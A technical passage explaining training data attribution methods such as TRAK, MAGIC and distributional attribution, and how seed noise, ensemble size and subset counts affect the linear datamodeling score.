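A third possibility is to compute the inner products between all pairs of gradients in each model, average them over the models, and apply the Newton formula once to the result. This gave an LDS of only 0.120. The matrix inverse makes the calculation nonlinear, so inverting an average is very different from averaging separate inverses. Park and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of kernel predictors approximates the network better than one predictor with an averaged kernel.

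The fifth step moves every score towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in size to exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.15, and a score of −0.05 becomes 0. The reason is that each prediction usually depends strongly on only a few training examples. The step raised the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on the tasks with two classes. For ImageNet, TRAK keeps 1,000 non-zero scores for each test image. An example with a final score of zero may therefore still have a small influence.

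### Cost and predictive power

The next table compares TRAK with datamodels and TracIn, an older method that sums the inner products of loss gradients at several stages of training. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK projection dimension | TRAK: models, LDS | Datamodels: models, LDS | TracIn: models, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4,000 | 5, 0.203 | 1,000, 0.162 | 100, 0.056 |
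| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 20, 0.271 | 5,000, 0.199 | 20, 0.056 |
| QNLI | 4,000 | 10, 0.416 | 20,000, 0.344 | 1, 0.077 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 100, 0.188 | 30,000, 0.145 | 1, 0.008 |

On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days on a single processor, and the datamodels would have taken about a year. Datamodels can outperform TRAK when they use many more models than the table lists. The two methods' scores for individual training examples differ considerably. On CIFAR-10, with 100 TRAK models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.26 over the training examples to which the datamodels gave non-zero scores.

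TracIn with 100 CIFAR-2 models has an LDS of 0.056, lower than the 0.096 that TRAK reaches with a single model. Averaging reduces TracIn's noise, but it can't make up for the missing inverse matrix. In an ablation, TRAK without that matrix also had an LDS of 0.056.

Restricting TRAK to last-layer gradients has a similar effect. With 100 models, this version reached 0.198 on CIFAR-2 and 0.120 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.516 and 0.413 for gradients of the whole network.

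In other experiments, Park and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples from the full training set. One experiment used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the total, and retrained ten times. The similarity between the model's representations of the image and the caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 when they instead removed the 400 examples whose representations were most similar to the pair's.

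A second removal experiment used 50 facts that a small language model, mT5, had learned during fine-tuning. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest for these facts lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for a similar number of texts chosen by BM25, a standard text-search method. Yet BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the texts labeled as stating each fact. A model can learn a fact from texts that don't state it. For example, it can learn that the largest pyramid is in Egypt by combining "the largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt".

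Removing the labelled texts themselves lowered accuracy by 12%. This figure is less comparable because there were only about 10,800 such texts, while the TRAK and BM25 removals each covered about 18,000.

### What a larger ensemble buys

Vary and colleagues derive a formula for how the LDS grows with the number of models in an ensemble. Write one model's prediction for subset S as G(S) + γ(S), where G is the expected prediction and γ is noise with mean zero. Averaging over E independent models leaves G unchanged and divides the variance of γ by E. The noise doesn't change the covariance between the predictions and the retrained outputs, but it adds to the variance in the denominator of the correlation. Hence

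LDS with E models ≈ (LDS with infinitely many)/√(1 + c/E)

where c is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance of γ across subsets divided by that of G. With c = 9, a single model reaches 32% of the limit, ten models reach 73%, and a hundred reach 96%.

Park and colleagues' CIFAR-2 figures allow a rough check of the formula. With k = 4,000, the LDS is 0.096 for one model and 0.203 for five. Fitting the formula to these two values gives a c of about 33 and predicts an LDS of 0.48 for 100 models. The measured value was 0.516, in a separate experiment that may have used another projection dimension. This is only rough evidence for the formula, which assumes a plain mean of finished scores rather than TRAK's product of two means. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors, since lowering or raising the five-model LDS by its reported error of 0.003 moves it to 0.44 or 0.54.

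Vary and colleagues use the formula to forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. With two members, the forecast was usually within 0.008 of the measured value. On CIFAR-10, members made of a single TRAK model were so noisy that the forecast needed five of them. The researchers also form members by combining 5, 10 or 20 models with TRAK's separate averages, then take an ordinary mean of the members' scores, so the number of trained models can exceed the number of members.

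The best projection dimension, k, also depends on the ensemble size. On CIFAR-2, the LDS rose and then fell as k increased, and it peaked at a higher k for larger ensembles. Park and colleagues suggest that a smaller k regularizes the regression, keeping it from fitting noise.

The algebra of the kernel scores supports this explanation. A training example's self-score is its kernel score when it is also the test example, and the self-scores of all training examples add up to k. CIFAR-2 has 10,000 training images, so the average self-score is 0.2 at k = 2,000. If k reached 10,000, every self-score would be 1 and every kernel score between two different training images would be 0, so the regression would capture nothing that the images share. Averaging over more models removes some of the noise that a large k introduces, so a larger ensemble can use a larger k.

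### Checkpoints instead of separate runs

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Using several checkpoints from each run gives more sets of weights without more training. Stopping the runs early also reduces training. The table shows results for both approaches on CIFAR-10, always with 100 sets of weights.

| Source of the weights | Projection dimension | LDS |
|---|---|---|
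| Checkpoints from 5 runs | 4,000 | 0.329 |
| Checkpoints from 10 runs | 4,000 | 0.350 |
| 100 separate runs | 4,000 | 0.355 |
| 100 runs, stopped at epoch 1 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 runs, stopped at epoch 10 | 1,000 | 0.265 |
| 100 runs, stopped at epoch 25 | 1,000 | 0.308 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The two halves of the table use different projection dimensions, so scores are comparable only within each half, and the difference between 0.355 and 0.308 doesn't measure an effect of early stopping. Taking the checkpoints from five runs instead of a hundred saves 95% of the training and keeps 93% of the LDS. Stopping at epoch 10 instead of 25 saves 60% of the training and keeps 86%. In these experiments, using many checkpoints from a few complete runs saves more training and keeps more of the LDS than stopping runs early.

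TRAK draws a new projection matrix for every checkpoint, so using more checkpoints averages out projection noise even when they come from the same run. This may help explain why the loss from using five runs is small, although checkpoints from one run are correlated because they share a seed and the same half of the data.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed TRAK scores from randomly initialized models and obtained a non-trivial LDS, which rose as the ensemble grew. Some of TRAK's predictive power therefore comes from the architecture and from similarities between the inputs rather than from training. A modest LDS is weak evidence that the scores depend on what a trained model has learned.

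### Dropout and LoRA ensembles

In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose two further ways to reduce training. For a dropout ensemble, they train a few networks and make several variants of each by switching off a random 10% of units in certain layers. TRAK then treats each variant as another model.

Deng and colleagues also ran TRAK repeatedly on the unaltered networks, changing only the random projection, to find out where the improvement came from. The table gives the LDS for a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, with a projection dimension of 2,048.

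| Calculations for each trained network | 1 network | 3 networks | 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25, with new projections | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25, with new projections and dropout | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

About 50% to 60% of the improvement comes from new projections alone, which suggests that much of the noise in a small TRAK ensemble is unrelated to training. However, the benefit of new projections soon levels off. For one network, increasing the number of projections from 10 to 25 raised the LDS only from 0.210 to 0.217. Dropout continued to help over the same range, raising the LDS from 0.249 to 0.316.

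Neither method replaces retraining completely. With 25 dropout variants for each network, going from one trained network to five still raised the LDS from 0.316 to 0.502. But it makes sense to try several projections of the existing network's gradients before training another network.

On three image-classification tasks, five trained networks with dropout had a higher LDS than 25 ordinary networks and required 80% less training. For a music-generation model, one network with dropout did better than ten without it.

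The variants reduce training and storage, but not the computation needed for attribution. Five networks with 25 variants each require 125 sets of gradients, compared with 25 sets for 25 ordinary networks. Because TRAK averages the weights 1 − pᵢ and the kernel scores separately, Deng and colleagues use the variants only for the weights, which don't need gradients, and compute the kernel scores from the unaltered networks. This approach roughly halved the attribution time at a similar LDS, but it used 14 times as much memory with 25 variants of the digit network.

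The second proposal uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a trained network's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Deng and colleagues trained a base network on the full dataset for ten epochs, then fine-tuned several LoRA versions for ten more, each on a random half of the data. One base network with three LoRA versions matched the LDS of five separately trained networks. Using LoRA reduced training time by 78%, attribution time by 61% and the number of stored weights by 80%.

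They tested LoRA only on the music model, which has 13 million weights, so the savings may be different for a large language model. Unlike TRAK's usual models, each LoRA version starts from a base network trained on all the data, including the examples left out of its half. LoRA's random subsets may therefore be less useful for duplicated examples than those of networks trained from scratch.

### TRAK and newer methods

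TRAK can't be ranked simply against the methods that researchers used in 2025 and 2026, because evaluations use different models and often omit some of the methods. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, tests MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar, but not TRAK, by retraining the language model GPT-2 400 times. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) includes TRAK, both with and without the weights 1 − pᵢ, alongside EK-FAC and SOURCE.

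TRAK's output function also doesn't suit every model. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, a variant called D-TRAK changes the output function and the loss. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), D-TRAK has a better LDS than TRAK.

EK-FAC (2023) and SOURCE (2024) are still standard comparisons. EK-FAC uses an approximation to the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example. SOURCE divides a training run into segments and approximates how an example's influence develops through them. Vary and colleagues average each method's scores over networks trained with different seeds, because a single network's scores contain noise from its training run. Their formula implies that averaging will raise a method's LDS if c is above zero and the method's expected predictions correlate positively with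 the retrained outputs.

Less noisy methods need fewer models to come close to their limit. On CIFAR-10, forecasts for EK-FAC needed only two members, while those for single-model TRAK needed five. This fits Vary and colleagues' observation that single-model TRAK scores have higher variance. A method that needs fewer models isn't necessarily more accurate, because its limit can be lower.

Random subsets are not essential for a high LDS either. Vary and colleagues trained all their EK-FAC models on the full dataset. Their ensemble of ten GPT-2 models, fine-tuned on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), reached an LDS of 0.464.

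MAGIC does not call for an average over seeds, because it estimates how changes to the data would affect one particular training run.

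## How many retrainings a test of data attribution needs

Testing a data attribution method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires retraining models on random subsets of the data. With M subsets and R training seeds for each, the test takes MR training runs. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and five seeds, or 500 runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOURCE, also used 100 subsets, but with 5 to 100 seeds depending on the task. Its CIFAR-10 test used 20 seeds, or 2,000 runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets and three seeds, or 192 runs.

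Bae and colleagues used as many seeds as they could because the scores of several methods, including TRAK and SOURCE, rose with the number of seeds, R. The scores rose because the extra seeds made the test less noisy, while the attribution methods stayed the same.

Vary and colleagues identify three sources of error in a measured LDS: seed noise in the retrained outputs, randomness in the attribution scores, and too few subsets. All three usually lower the score.

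### How seed noise lowers the score

For one test example and subset S, the measured value is the mean of R outputs, which equals the expected output F(S) plus the mean of the R seed errors.

The errors average zero on every subset and are independent of the attribution method's prediction, so they don't change its covariance with the output. They do add to the output's variance, which becomes σ_F² + σ_ε²/R, where σ_F² is the variance of F across subsets and σ_ε² is the variance due to the seed. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

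measured correlation = ρ/√(1 + λ/R), with λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

where ρ is the noise-free correlation and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio. This weakening is called attenuation. The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, whereas the LDS uses ranks, but the two behave similarly here.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for each test example in three tasks. The median was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. So on CIFAR-10, the seed typically causes more than three times as much variance in the output as the choice of which half of the data to train on. Some of the difference between tasks may arise because the CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights, while the other two tasks fine-tune a pretrained model. The table shows what a noise-free correlation of 0.50 becomes at these values of λ.

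| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding subsets would not change these figures. Keeping the loss below 5% takes 32 seeds per subset on CIFAR-10, four on WikiText-2 and two on QNLI. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the problem, because researchers compute them by resampling the subsets. With enough subsets, the interval around 0.39 would be too narrow to include the noise-free value of 0.50.

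### Removing one example or half the data

The noise-to-signal ratio also depends on how much the subsets differ. If the effects of the training examples add up, the sum of m effects drawn at random from n, without replacement, has a variance of m(1 − m/n) times the variance of a single effect. This multiplier is 12,500 for random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 1 for subsets that leave out one image. If the seed noise stays the same, a λ of 3.43 for halves therefore corresponds to about 43,000 for subsets that leave out one image.

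This helps explain why Bae and colleagues saw every method's LDS drop sharply when the subsets left out only one example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) also found that training noise affects both the attribution scores and the retrained outputs used to check them. It recommends testing only pairs of training and test examples with little noise, and concludes that data attribution can't be used if no such pairs exist.

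That conclusion is too strong if effects are roughly additive, because the noise-free Pearson correlation over random halves then equals the correlation between the attribution scores and the true effects of single examples. Retraining on halves therefore tests the same scores with far less noise. A test on halves shows less about removing one example as effects become less additive.

### Subtracting the noise

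Vary and colleagues estimate the seed noise and remove its contribution, as follows:

1. Train models with at least two seeds on each subset.
2. For each subset, compute the mean of the outputs and their sample variance.
3. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate σ_ε².
4. Compute the variance of the means across subsets and subtract the estimated σ_ε²/R, which leaves an estimate of σ_F².
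5. Divide the covariance between the predictions and the means by the standard deviation of the predictions and the estimated σ_F.

For example, let σ_F² be 1 and σ_ε² be 3.43, with two seeds per subset. The means then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and the noise lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance of 1.715 recovers σ_F² = 1, and the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √2.715, or 0.50.

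Two seeds give only a crude estimate of the seed variance for a single subset, but the third step averages these estimates over all the subsets. With 100 subsets and Gaussian noise, the standard error of the averaged estimate is about 14% of the true variance. One seed per subset can't provide this estimate.

With a fixed budget of N training runs, using more seeds means using fewer subsets. For plain averaging, Vary and colleagues prove that the typical error is at most of the order of

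√(R/N) + λ/R

The first term comes from having few subsets and the second from attenuation. More seeds reduce the second term but increase the first. With plain averaging, the best compromise is to increase R slowly with the budget, and the bound then shrinks as N^(−1/3). With the correction, R can stay at two, and the bound shrinks as N^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction.

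Suppose the budget for CIFAR-10 is 600 runs and the noise-free correlation is 0.50. Using 30 subsets with 20 seeds each, without the correction, would give an estimate of about 0.46, with the sampling error of only 30 subsets. Using 300 subsets with two seeds each, with the correction, would give an estimate close to 0.50. In the experiments, plain averages levelled off near the values the formula predicts, while the corrected estimates kept improving. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it.

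The subtraction can fail when the signal is weak, because the estimated seed contribution may exceed the observed variance. The basic algorithm then returns a correlation of zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues instead kept the corrected variance to at least a quarter of the observed variance. This floor leaves some attenuation when λ/R exceeds 3, which with two seeds means test examples with λ above 6.

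To get a score comparable with published five-seed scores, a researcher can divide the corrected correlation by √(1 + λ/5), which puts the five-seed attenuation back. With two seeds per subset, this reproduced the five-seed LDS as accurately as training five models per subset, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs. Using two seeds instead of five would cut the number of runs by a factor of 2.5 if both approaches needed the same number of subsets.

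### Too few subsets

The Spearman correlation has another bias, which would remain even if the outputs contained no seed noise. A subset's rank among the M sampled subsets is only a rough guide to its position among all possible subsets. As a result, the average Spearman correlation over repeated samples is

ρₛ + 3(τ − ρₛ)/(M + 1)

where ρₛ is its value over all subsets and τ is Kendall's correlation. Kendall's correlation is the probability that the predictions and the outputs put two random subsets in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders.

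If the data are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρₛ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333. The expected score is then 0.393 with four subsets, 0.469 with 32 and 0.478 with 100. At 100 subsets the bias is less than 0.005, whereas seed noise on CIFAR-10 lowers the score by about 0.11 with five seeds per subset. A researcher with 100 subsets should therefore correct for seed noise first.

To remove the subset bias, Vary and colleagues use an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

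corrected score = [(M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall]/(M − 2)

The earlier example with four subsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The predictions ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.667. The corrected score is (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.667)/2 = 1, even though one pair is in the wrong order. The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate from so few subsets is unreliable.

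An LDS usually averages over many test examples, which reduces this scatter but not the bias. In a CIFAR-10 test of scores from 100 TRAK models, Vary and colleagues averaged over 2,000 test examples. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it, and even four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. They found similar gains for EK-FAC and SOURCE, and on handwritten digits.

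The result for four subsets still required 160 trained models, 40 for each subset. The researchers measured the 3.2% error against the ordinary score for the 300 subsets from which they drew the four, so it doesn't include the error in that score. A test with fewer test examples, such as the 50 that *Bergson* uses, averages out less of the scatter, so its accuracy depends more on the number of subsets.

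### Forecasting the score of a larger ensemble

An ensemble of E members scores the noise-free limit divided by √(1 + c/E), where c is the attribution method's noise-to-signal ratio. Dividing this expression for E members by the same expression for K members gives a forecast:

score with E members ≈ score with K members × √[(1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)]

If c = 2 and an ensemble of two members scores 0.30, the predicted score for ten members is 0.30 × √(2/1.2), or about 0.39. For a hundred members it is 0.42, which is also the limit to two decimal places. Going from two members to ten would therefore give most of the available gain.

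To estimate c, Vary and colleagues subtract one member's predictions from another's on every subset. The part the members share cancels, and half the variance of the differences estimates the noise variance of a single member. Subtracting 1/K of this noise variance from the variance of the averaged predictions leaves the signal variance. Each prediction is a sum of existing attribution scores, so estimating c requires no retraining on the subsets.

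On WikiText-2, forecasts from two members were within 0.005 of the measured scores. But two members provide only one set of differences, which was not enough for the noisier scores of single TRAK models. The forecast also assumes that new members resemble the existing ones and are independent of them, so it wouldn't apply to additional checkpoints from the same training runs.

The two kinds of noise multiply. Suppose a method's limit is 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and c is 2. One member tested with five seeds per subset would score

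0.50/√[(1 + 3.43/5)(1 + 2/1)] = 0.22

Correcting for seed noise raises this to 0.29, the accuracy of that one member's scores. The remaining gap to 0.50 is a real weakness of those scores. Someone who will use a single member should therefore report 0.29 and treat 0.50 as a forecast of what a very large ensemble could achieve.

### Where the data depart from the assumptions

The correction for seed noise assumes that each training run has its own random seed, independent of the others and of the randomness in the attribution method. The CIFAR-10 and QNLI tests meet this condition, but the WikiText-2 test does not, because it follows *Bergson* in using the same set of seeds for every subset.

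A seed that raises the output by 0.2 on every subset doesn't change the order of the subsets, but it increases the variance between seeds within each subset. The correction would then subtract too much and make the score too high. Vary and colleagues therefore subtract each seed's mean output across subsets before they estimate the noise. Shared seeds can still make the subsets' results depend on one another, and the proofs about error rates don't cover that case.

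The Pearson corrections don't require normally distributed data, but converting the result to a Spearman correlation does. If the predictions and outputs are jointly normal,

ρₛ = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.483. Across 220 combinations of task, attribution method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the two correlations differed by up to about 0.02, and the formula for normal data accounted for all but 0.006 of the difference.

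The outputs are not always normally distributed. On CIFAR-10, extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution, but averaging more seeds reduced the excess. With more averaging, some departures from normality remained on QNLI, and they grew on WikiText-2. Averaging removes seed noise, so the WikiText-2 result suggests that the expected outputs are not normally distributed across subsets. The additional conversion error was still small, at most 0.004 on WikiText-2 and 0.0014 on the other two tasks. Tasks with more extreme outputs could have larger errors, and comparing the converted Pearson score with an ordinary Spearman score would help detect them.

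### Comparing reported scores

A low LDS may mean that the attribution scores are poor, that the test is noisy, or both. In Park and colleagues' five-seed tests, TRAK had an LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI. Multiplying each by √(1 + λ/5), with the median λ for its task, gives about 0.35 and 0.42. This calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations as Pearson correlations and applies one λ to every test example, but it suggests that about half of the gap between the two tasks comes from seed noise in the tests.

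Scores based on different numbers of seeds are not comparable, even for the same task. On CIFAR-10, a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would score 0.39 with the five seeds used by Park and colleagues and 0.46 with the 20 used by Bae and colleagues. A paper that compared its own 20-seed score with a published five-seed score could therefore report an improvement of 0.07 even if the two methods were equally accurate.

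Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer. For any one test example, seed noise multiplies every method's Pearson correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the methods rank. It can still change how they rank on average across test examples, because noisier examples contribute less to the average.

Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained models, 12,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the other two tasks. Researchers can test a new attribution method on these tasks without retraining any models on subsets. For a new task, a sensible starting point is to train with two seeds on each of as many subsets as the budget allows. Reporting the numbers of seeds and subsets, λ, and both the raw and corrected scores lets readers compare the result with others.

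## Explaining one model or the spread of models

Averaging data attributions over retrained models, as TRAK does, estimates how a new model would typically behave if the training data changed, which helps a developer who is about to train again. But the average can't show how a particular deployed model would have differed, which an auditor may need to know. It can also miss changes in how much models vary between training runs. In 2025, researchers proposed methods for both problems.

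### Error that comes from the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, begin with the error in predicting a model's output. Give each training example a weight of 1 if it is included and 0 if it is left out, and let w be the list of weights. If f(w) is the output of a model trained on this data and f̂(w) is the prediction, the expected squared error over training runs is

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

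The first term is reducible, because a better attribution method can make it smaller. The second, the variance between models trained on the same data, is irreducible because nothing in the data can predict it. For example, if half of all runs output 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the best prediction is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.09.

The irreducible part can be large. Vary and colleagues found a typical noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 for CIFAR-10. At that ratio, even a perfect prediction of the mean output would have a correlation of only 1/√4.43, or 0.48, with the outputs of individual new models.

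Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second term by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that a given dataset always produces the same model. In this setting, which they call single-model data attribution, the question becomes what a run with the same initial weights and the same batches would produce if the removed examples had zero weight.

### Differentiating through a training run

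MAGIC calculates how the final output responds to a small change in each example's weight, and assumes that the response continues in a straight line:

f̂(w) = f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ

Here f(1) is the output with every example included, and the derivatives are taken at that point. Computing them requires following each example's effect through all later training steps.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Each training step moves θ halfway towards the label of one example, and the example's weight multiplies the size of the step. Example A, with label 4, comes first and moves θ from 0 to 2. Example B, with label 6, then moves it from 2 to 4. The derivative of the final θ with respect to B's weight is 2, the size of B's step. A's step was also of size 2, but B's step halves the effect of any earlier change to θ, so the derivative for A is 1.

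| Removed | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

The last prediction is wrong because the derivative for A assumes that B's step will still take place.

For a real network, the calculation works backwards from the last training step and tracks how sensitive the final output is to the training state at each step. One backward pass scores every training example for one test output. MAGIC uses an existing algorithm, REPLAY, to reconstruct earlier states as needed. For T training steps, REPLAY takes the equivalent of about T + T log T steps and keeps only about log T states in memory.

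The order of the data affects the answer. If B came before A, θ would end at 3.5, and the derivative for A would be 0.5 instead of 1. The average over both orders is 0.75, which is wrong for both runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over seeds gives a perfect prediction of the mean, but the mean isn't enough to recover the single-model predictions.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, observed a similar effect of order in a network for handwritten digits. They swapped the positions of two training images of the same class and left the rest of the order unchanged. Existing attribution methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Panda and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency to correct. For someone explaining a single run, however, both scores could be right, because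 the image may have mattered more in one run than in the other.

### Accuracy, cost and access to training

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training data, retrained with all the random choices fixed and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, whereas the other two methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores declined as the share of removed data rose to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

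The comparison is less favourable to TRAK and EK-FAC than the usual tests. Researchers normally judge them by how well they predict an average over seeds, but here they had to predict a single run. The removals also had a smaller effect. If the effects of examples add up, removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 produces only about 1/25 of the variance that removing a random half does. The score of 0.25 is therefore not comparable with an LDS from random halves.

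For each test output, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes 15 minutes on a single processor for one test image, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. Their running time hardly changes with the number of test images, but MAGIC's grows in proportion, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 images. The 2,000 test images that Park and colleagues used would take MAGIC about 500 hours.

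Running MAGIC requires the optimizer's state and the batch of data at every training step, or the means to recreate them exactly. An outside auditor with only the final weights would therefore need the developer's cooperation.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. A developer who makes the procedure smooth and retrains gets a different model, so auditing a deployed model requires that it was trained with a smooth procedure whose details the developer kept.

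### A change that the mean misses

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should explain. Training on one dataset with many seeds gives a distribution of outputs, and retraining without an example gives another. The paper defines the example's influence as the difference between the two distributions.

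This difference can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance. To find the Wasserstein distance, one pairs each output before the removal with one after it, so that the outputs move as little as possible overall, then takes the root mean square of the distances moved.

Suppose every model trained on the full dataset gives a medical scan a 0.5 probability of showing a disease. The table compares three possible results of removing one training example.

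| Outputs after the removal | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every run | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 in half the runs, 1 in the other half | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 in 2% of runs, 0.5 in the rest | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

In the second case, the example has no influence on the mean, but without it half the models would give one answer with certainty and the other half would give the opposite answer with certainty. In a single run with a fixed seed, removing the example changes the output by 0.5, and the seed determines whether the output rises or falls.

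Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a regression with one input variable. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction the most, but another point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. On handwritten digits, they used their method to find training examples predicted to have a large effect on the variance and a small one on the mean, and retraining confirmed these effects.

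They also ranked random subsets of the training data by each kind of influence, for one network that predicts concrete strength and another that classifies handwritten digits. The top 10% by mean influence and by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% for concrete and 54% for digits. The overlap between mean and variance influence was 8% for concrete and 11% for digits, about what two random rankings would give.

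However, the top 10% consisted of only two of the 20 subsets. Each variance came from 50 models, which gives a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are normally distributed. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore be sampling noise.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS that test whether a method ranks subsets correctly by variance or Wasserstein influence. These versions can detect errors of scale, which don't affect the ordinary LDS. In their tests, only unrolled differentiation, which follows the training run as MAGIC does, captured changes in variance well.

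They also tested removing single examples, where seed noise tends to obscure the effect. For the concrete network, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% for means over hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the method could predict the small change in the mean without fixing the randomness. This doesn't mean it could predict how any one model would change.

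### Shifting trained models with influence functions

To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues take a set of trained models and shift the weights of each by the estimated effect of removing the example. The shifted models stand in for models trained without it, and comparing the two sets gives the changes in the mean, the variance and the Wasserstein distance. Unrolled differentiation can supply the shift, but it is expensive for long training runs. An influence function needs only the trained weights:

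shift = (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓₖ

where N is the number of training examples, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the removed example's loss. For example, if a model fits one number θ to N labels by least squares, θ is their mean. The formula predicts that removing the label y will shift θ by (θ − y)/N. The exact shift is (θ − y)/(N − 1).

The standard derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove without this assumption that the shift from unrolled differentiation approaches the one from the influence function if the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, training settles in a local minimum, and some further conditions hold. The two shifts may still differ along directions in which the loss is flat.

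In the example with A and B, the order mattered because training stopped after two large steps. With many passes and smaller and smaller steps, θ would approach 5 in either order, and the order would no longer affect the derivatives either. On the concrete dataset, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little.

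A second proof treats the trained weights as random draws from a distribution that favours low loss. As the distribution favours low loss more strongly, influence functions give the best small shift from the full dataset's distribution to the reduced dataset's. This result doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum either.

Both proofs concern small changes around minima that training has already found. If removing an example sent some runs to a quite different minimum, shifting the existing models slightly could miss that change. Influence functions may therefore work well when the spread of models changes gradually but fail when the outputs split into separate groups.

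### Influence as a test under randomness

An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated the effect of removing a training example as a random variable. It compared 50 sets of weights trained with the example to 50 trained without it, with each group made up of five checkpoints from each of ten runs. It then used a t-test to check whether the mean change in a test image's loss was distinguishable from zero, given the variation between models.

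With different initial weights, the average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, it was 0.025 and 0.487. A larger p-value means that noise obscures more of the effect. But a well-calibrated test should give an average of about 0.5 when there is no effect, so the values are better for comparing settings than as probabilities of error. The training sets had only 150 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

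One attribution method, the cosine similarity of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST when the initial weights varied. Its scores were much more stable than the true effects they were meant to estimate, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

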